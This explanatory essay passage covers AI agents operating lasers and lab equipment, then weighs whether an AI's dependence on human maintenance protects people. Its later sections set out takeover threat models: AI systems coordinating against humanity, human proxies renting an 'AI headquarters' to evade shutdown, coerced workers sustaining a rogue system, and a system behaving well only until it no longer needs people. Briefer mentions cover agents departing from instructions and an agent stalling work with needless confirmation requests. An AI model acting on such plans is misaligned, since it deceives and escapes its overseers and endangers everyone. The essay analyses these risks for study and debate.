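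Anthropic gives a success rate of 99.3 percent for recovery without human help, and QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) confirms the figure. The researchers disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each, and the controller brought it back to the right frequency in 695 of 700 trials. Easy cases took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds and the hardest took about 10 to 14. In all five failures, the controller correctly reported that it had failed, and the laser was back on target before the next trial. Outside these trials, the laser lost its frequency by itself 43 times during the project, and the controller recovered it every time.

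This is very good evidence of Claude writing a laser controller, but not of Claude operating a laser. The controller is an ordinary program with no AI in it. To write it, Claude repeatedly proposed a recovery method, tried it on the real laser, checked the instruments and revised the method, often at night. People set the goals, reviewed the steps and decided what counted as proof. More than once, a laser specialist stopped Claude before it put effort into something that looked right but wasn't.

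According to noze, an earlier script by QuEra's own engineers worked 58 percent of the time. That figure is secondhand and may be unreliable, because noze says the script took several months to write, while QuEra says two to three weeks.

In a second project, Claude controlled the machine while it ran. It adjusted twelve settings that affect how steadily the laser holds its frequency, and tried about 12,500 combinations. Some combinations made the laser lose its lock, but the system detected and reversed each one. A separate instrument, which Claude's adjustments could not affect, later showed that its tuning was as good as an expert's across most of the range. Claude's tuning was much better near one frequency, where the expert had missed a resonance that normal tuning instruments don't show.

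The laser work went much better than the beach ball task because the laser's instruments report its condition in numbers within seconds, and most mistakes do no harm. An agent can make thousands of mistakes and keep trying, and it doesn't need to know what adjusting a laser feels like. With a rolling ball, the model has to judge the ball's position from video, and by the time it has worked out its mistake, the ball has moved. On this evidence, the form of the feedback and the consequences of a mistake matter more than whether the system has a body.

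Unlike the agents in the Hugging Face attack, QuEra's agent was also cautious. noze reports that the agent often stopped to ask for confirmation before steps it considered slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night because nobody was awake to answer. QuEra preferred that to an agent that was too bold.

### Dilutions and foam

At Carnegie Mellon, an AI agent ran dose-response experiments, which measure how a substance's effect changes with its concentration. The agent coordinated a liquid dispenser, a robot arm that carried the sample plates, a reader that measured each sample, and cameras. Anthropic says the work went about three times faster than before.

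According to noze, the agent corrected a faulty experiment in one run without human help. The highest concentration in its first attempt was too strong for the plate reader, so the measurements flattened out and fitted the expected curve badly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration, ran the experiment again and accepted the new result.

The researchers also set up six dangerous situations, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. This was the right thing to test, but six is a small sample. A safety check that misses a third of faults would still catch all six about 9 percent of the time.

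Claude had more trouble at Genentech, a biotechnology company, where it was testing how fast a machine should transfer a protein solution. The solution foamed, which caused errors. R&D World reports that Claude mistook these for software failures and that its first response made more foam. According to noze, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid further.

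This is the strongest support for the embodiment objection in any of the pilots. Claude could presumably have explained why stirring makes foam, but it did not connect an error message to froth it couldn't see. Once the researchers told it about the bubbles, it moved to clean wells and mixed less for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson for later use. A system with no grasp of liquids couldn't have made such good use of one hint, but Claude still needed someone who knew about the bubbles to provide it.

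Earlier laboratory results fit this pattern. Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4, planned and ran chemical reactions with automated equipment and improved their conditions, using tools and goals that people had chosen. A 2025 study of AI agents that operate an atomic-force microscope found that answering questions about the subject well did not reliably mean an agent could operate the instrument well. Zhu and Cai review both results and note that the microscope agents sometimes departed from their instructions, which the microscope researchers called "sleepwalking".

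### Have interfaces outrun reliability?

Developers are making physical interfaces available to AI systems. Universal Robots plans to add MHS support to its robotics platform, and Tecan is adding it to the machines that dispense liquids in many laboratories. Hugging Face is adding it to its robotics library, and Raspberry Pi to several of its small computers. They are doing this before Anthropic has finished the safety evaluations it plans to build with its partners. According to The Next Web, European machinery rules will begin to cover AI-based safety functions on January 20, 2027.

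Zhu and Cai conclude from their review that interfaces for action have expanded more convincingly than the evidence for "verifiable autonomy". In their usage, a system has verifiable autonomy if it can pursue a goal over time, under authority that someone gave it, and people can independently check its success and side effects. They present this conclusion as a judgment about the examples they examined, not a measurement of the whole field.

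AI systems can now issue commands to a robot dog, a drone and laboratory equipment that language models could not have managed a few years ago. There is little evidence that they can be trusted to do this without supervision, and much of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

However, the comparison is slightly biased against reliability. One demonstration proves that an interface exists, but it takes hundreds of trials to show that a system works 99 percent of the time. The evidence for interfaces would therefore look stronger even if both had improved equally. A driver also counts as an expansion of interfaces as soon as it is released, whether or not anyone has used it to connect a device.

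QuEra's laser is an exception because it was tested in 700 trials and checked against an absolute reference. But the engineers got that reliability by taking the AI out of the running system. They gave the agent a wide interface while it was learning, then kept only the program it wrote, which they could read line by line. This approach works for a laser with seven known kinds of fault, but it would work less well for a greenhouse, where a new kind of problem, such as a stuck gate, might come up.

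Andon Labs' drone results suggest that AI systems may become reliable at a task within months of first being able to do it, so the gap between capability and reliability may be temporary. One benchmark in one simulated office isn't enough to confirm this, but the results do show that a judgment based on systems from 2025 can quickly go out of date.

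## How long would such a system depend on people to keep it running?

Even an AI system that could operate any robot without mistakes would need electricity, and the servers it ran on would wear out. At present people supply the fuel, the spare parts and the new chips. If a system can't run without people, it seems to have a strong reason not to harm them. The journalist Timothy B. Lee has made versions of this argument for more than a decade.

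Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarizes an early argument that Lee published at Vox. He argued that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair, and that this is unlikely to change. In his view, robots that could build, fix and supply every machine in the world would be so complex that they would need still more robots to service them, and so on without end. He said life solved this problem by starting with the cell, which is relatively simple and copies itself.

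The regress of robots needing other robots to repair them can end with two robots that can repair each other, just as one surgeon can operate on another. The robots could also start with the factories people have already built, rather than with something as simple as a cell. The harder problem is making every part they need. If they can make everything except one type of bearing, they still depend on whoever makes that bearing.

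Lee returned to the subject in *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world* (2023), in his newsletter Understanding AI. He wrote that few if any robots had the dexterity to fix power lines and underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. In a discussion with readers, he added that the right response to hostile AI was not to put AI in control of weapons and other key infrastructure. His reassurance therefore depends partly on people following that advice.

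### The off switch and the repair crew

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) argues the opposite. He supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities and no bodies coordinate against humanity. He assumes that training such a system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year.

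He accepts that people could unplug servers that were causing trouble, and that this would hinder the AI systems. The systems would therefore seek an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies could rent it for them in their own names.

Karnofsky's headquarters scenario addresses the worry about an off switch but barely covers power, repair or chips. An off switch protects people only if somebody notices a problem and decides to use it, whereas the servers would eventually stop if people just failed to turn up to maintain them. The headquarters would still need technicians and a grid connection. But only the people who maintain it would have to cooperate, and they might think they were working for an ordinary company.

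Lee replied that somebody would notice, even if the AI systems had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers who realized they were building killer robots might report it. Building on a deserted island would require ports and airports first, and the US government would probably wonder about the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but a global war would require heavier equipment.

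This argument is convincing for a robot army but much less so for a data center, which would look like any other and raise few questions about what its programs were for.

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee's Understanding AI review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that a rogue system would start with far fewer resources than the governments and companies opposing it. However intelligent it was, it would also have to run slow experiments in the physical world, while people could ask other AI models for advice. Karnofsky's scenario rules out that last defense by assuming that most of the other models are on the rogue system's side.

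### From the server back to the mine

Data centers use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), and the International Energy Agency expects their demand to more than double by 2030. Each data center depends on a long chain of suppliers, and every supplier combines automation with human work.

| Link | What already runs automatically | What people still do |
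|---|---|---|
| Servers | Software moves work away from failed machines | Replace chips, drives and cables |
| Cooling | Controllers adjust pumps and fans | Repair pumps, clean filters, treat water |
| Power grid | Protective switches isolate faults | Repair lines and transformers |
| Power stations | Solar panels and wind turbines generate power unattended | Deliver fuel to other stations, overhaul turbines |
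| Chip factories | Machines process silicon wafers and carry them between steps | Fix and adjust the machines |
| Mines and transport | Some mines use driverless trucks | Much of the loading, driving and repair |

Routine operation is often automatic, but repair usually needs people. Lee guesses that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories, and that people stay because the machines sometimes break.

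*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone at which AI would stop depending on people. An AI population is *self-sufficient* if it controls enough chips, power stations, factories and robots to keep making copies of itself indefinitely, even if every human suddenly died. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, would like someone to properly measure how long AI would depend on people.

To stop depending on people, AI systems would have to do far more than stay switched on. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence explains that they would first have to maintain and eventually replace the equipment that keeps them running. More efficient software would let them run more copies on the same chips for a while, but after that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build facilities to house them. They would also have to prepare for rare disasters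 such as geomagnetic storms.

Some of the necessary knowledge may not be written down. In Cotra and Lee's debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable system could do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error.

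Trial and error works best while the rest of the supply chain is still running. A system that has to learn chipmaking after its suppliers have died must do so before its existing chips or power fail.

### An unrepaired cluster

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 language models gives a rough idea of how long such a system's chips would last. The company used 16,384 graphics chips to train its largest model and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty chips caused 148 of these, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. If each of those 220 interruptions meant a lost chip, 1.3 percent of the chips failed in 54 days, a rate of about 9 percent a year.

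If 9 percent of the remaining chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after *t* years is 0.91ᵗ. It falls to one half when

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.91 ≈ 7.3 years

provided that power and cooling last.

Not every interruption permanently disables a chip. Some memory errors clear after a reset, because the chip can substitute spare memory for the damaged part. Software bugs caused another 54 interruptions, which a restart or a corrected program can resolve. Network switches and cables caused 35, which may need a technician but leave the chips intact. If half of the 220 chip and memory faults were temporary, the cluster would lose about 4.5 percent of its chips a year and take 15 years to shrink by half.

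Each server held eight of these chips. If one failed chip disabled its whole server, only 47 percent of the servers would still work after a year at the 9 percent failure rate. Software that could isolate the failed chip would avoid much of this loss.

A system might not need many chips, either. Eight are enough to run a fairly large model, and if 9 percent failed each year, it would take about 80 years for 16,384 chips to fall to eight. The real figure would be much lower, since parts fail more often as they age. Even so, the electricity would probably fail before the chips did. Backup generators at data centers typically have fuel for a few days at most. Gas-fired power stations stop when their gas supply is cut off, while coal-fired ones can run until their stockpiles are used up. A small installation with its own solar panels and batteries could last much longer, until something like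 an inverter or a cooling pump broke.

### How few people would be enough?

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants to track how that number falls, because a system that needs a thousand people is in a very different position from one that needs a million. Once a system needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to keep it running.

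These people might not need much training. Cotra describes unskilled workers who wear head cameras and earpieces and follow an AI system's instructions. This would extend the greenhouse example, in which a person is hired for an errand, to a whole industry. Lee thinks such a society could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

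He doubts that a thousand workers would be enough, because the jobs are so spread out. If the system needs a mineral from Chile, somebody has to be at the mine when the machinery jams. Other people have to climb telephone poles or pull cables through crawl spaces. A robot may do 99 percent of each job, but a person still has to be nearby for the rest.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. His caution comes from years of writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he saw sidewalk delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

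### Ten million robots

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, and companies installed 542,000 that year. Most industrial robots stay in one place and do a narrow range of jobs, so they could not help repair a fallen power line.

Humanoid robots might be able to do the work of keeping such a system running, but there are far fewer of them than other robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that a shortage of high-precision reducers, a type of gear used in robot joints, limits production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times current output, which implies that about 17,000 are made each year now. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. Across all kinds of robot, production doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely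 between kinds.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The industrial explosion*, published by the research organization Forethought, that growth could be much faster if AI took over human work. In their first stage, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robots and their factories could then double about once a year using current physical technology. The third stage relies on nanotechnology and could shorten the doubling time to days. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for the second stage. He says data on US industry imply that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

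Suppose that replacing human maintenance workers would take ten million humanoids, and that the robots never wear out. Factories starting at 17,000 robots a year would produce ten million in about nine years if output doubled every year, or in about 22 years if it doubled every three years. If each robot lasted only one year, it would take about 28 years at the slower growth rate to have ten million working at once.

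Lee considers durability a serious obstacle because a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. He also expects specialized machines to stay cheaper for most jobs, with people doing the remaining 1 to 5 percent. In that case, robots could multiply quickly and people would still be essential.

Components and factories are another problem for the fast forecasts. Epoch AI finds that robot output can't grow much above its current trend until new factories open. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, which is about plans for giant computing clusters rather than robots, points out that nobody can ramp up production of one high-end product without ramping up everything that goes into it. People also take time to make and approve plans. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just planning its next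 collider.

These objections don't directly contradict the yearly doubling, because Davidson and Hadshar assume AI already does all cognitive work. Automated engineers could design a factory faster, and robots could build it without waiting for a construction crew. But they would still need the gears, and a planning authority run by people could still take a year to answer, so the objections are strongest against the idea that growth would speed up immediately.

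Davidson and Hadshar's first stage is a problem for the dependence argument in any case, because it would give AI systems far more influence over physical production while people still did the physical work.

### What would an AI system need to cause extinction?

For its 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the US research institute RAND started from the hypothesis that no scenario its researchers could describe would make AI conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one that would. The researchers considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens, and geoengineering used to damage the climate deliberately. RAND calls its method scenario-based analysis (The Sociable calls it wargaming), so the results are reasoned judgments about possible events rather than records of how anything behaved.

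Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, discusses the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. To cause human extinction, an AI system would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep operating without human maintainers.

The study found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. The Sociable reports that it could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Those conditions concern the access people give the AI, and they don't require it to keep running without people to maintain it.

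A disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. If Cotra and Lee are right that AI systems currently need tens of millions of people to maintain them, 800,000 would be far too few. An AI system trying to kill everyone would probably break down before it could track down and kill the survivors.

The requirement is weaker if the harm continues by itself. Some industrial greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years, so they would keep warming the planet long after the factories that released them had stopped. A pathogen that is already spreading can also keep spreading without a data center.

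### Does needing people make a system safe?

A system that plans to keep running and needs people to do so has a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but that need doesn't give it a reason to leave them free. Landowners depended on serfs for their food, but this didn't lead them to treat serfs well. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

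A system that depends on people also has a reason to end that dependence. The forum post *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that the hard part of killing humanity would be automating the economy first, because AI systems wouldn't want to inherit an economy that no longer worked. In its scenario, rival powers automate their economies and armies under pressure from a war that an AI system has secretly engineered. Automation may not require such a war. Chip companies can't keep up with demand, and Cotra expects them and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can because it is profitable.

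People could try to preserve this dependence deliberately. A reader of Lee's 2023 article suggested banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers. The reader argued that such a ban would be easier to enforce than a rule against connecting repair robots to the internet, since inspectors can see whether a robot has capable hands, but admitted that the economic cost would be huge. Every country would also have to resist the temptation to cheat.

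If the system will eventually stop depending on people, its good behavior before then is hard to interpret. It would cooperate with its technicians whether it had no wish to harm anyone or was waiting until it no longer needed them.

The argument from dependence applies only to a system that values its own future operation. The greenhouse program, for example, needs electricity only until the morning. If an action would save the plants but black out the city at noon, the program would have no reason to avoid it unless its objective gave weight to something besides the plants. A short horizon like BoMAI's therefore also removes any reason to protect what the system would need later.

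A system can also be wrong about what it needs. Mythos 5 convinced itself that real companies were part of a simulation, and a system that made a similar mistake about a power grid wouldn't expect to lose anything by damaging it. Even people who have thought about the question for years disagree about how little a system would need to start over. Some think that a few solar-powered chips and a remotely operated robot could scavenge parts and rebuild. Others think that without world trade, robot production would stall for centuries. A system that acted on the first view might discover that the second was correct only after it had done the damage.
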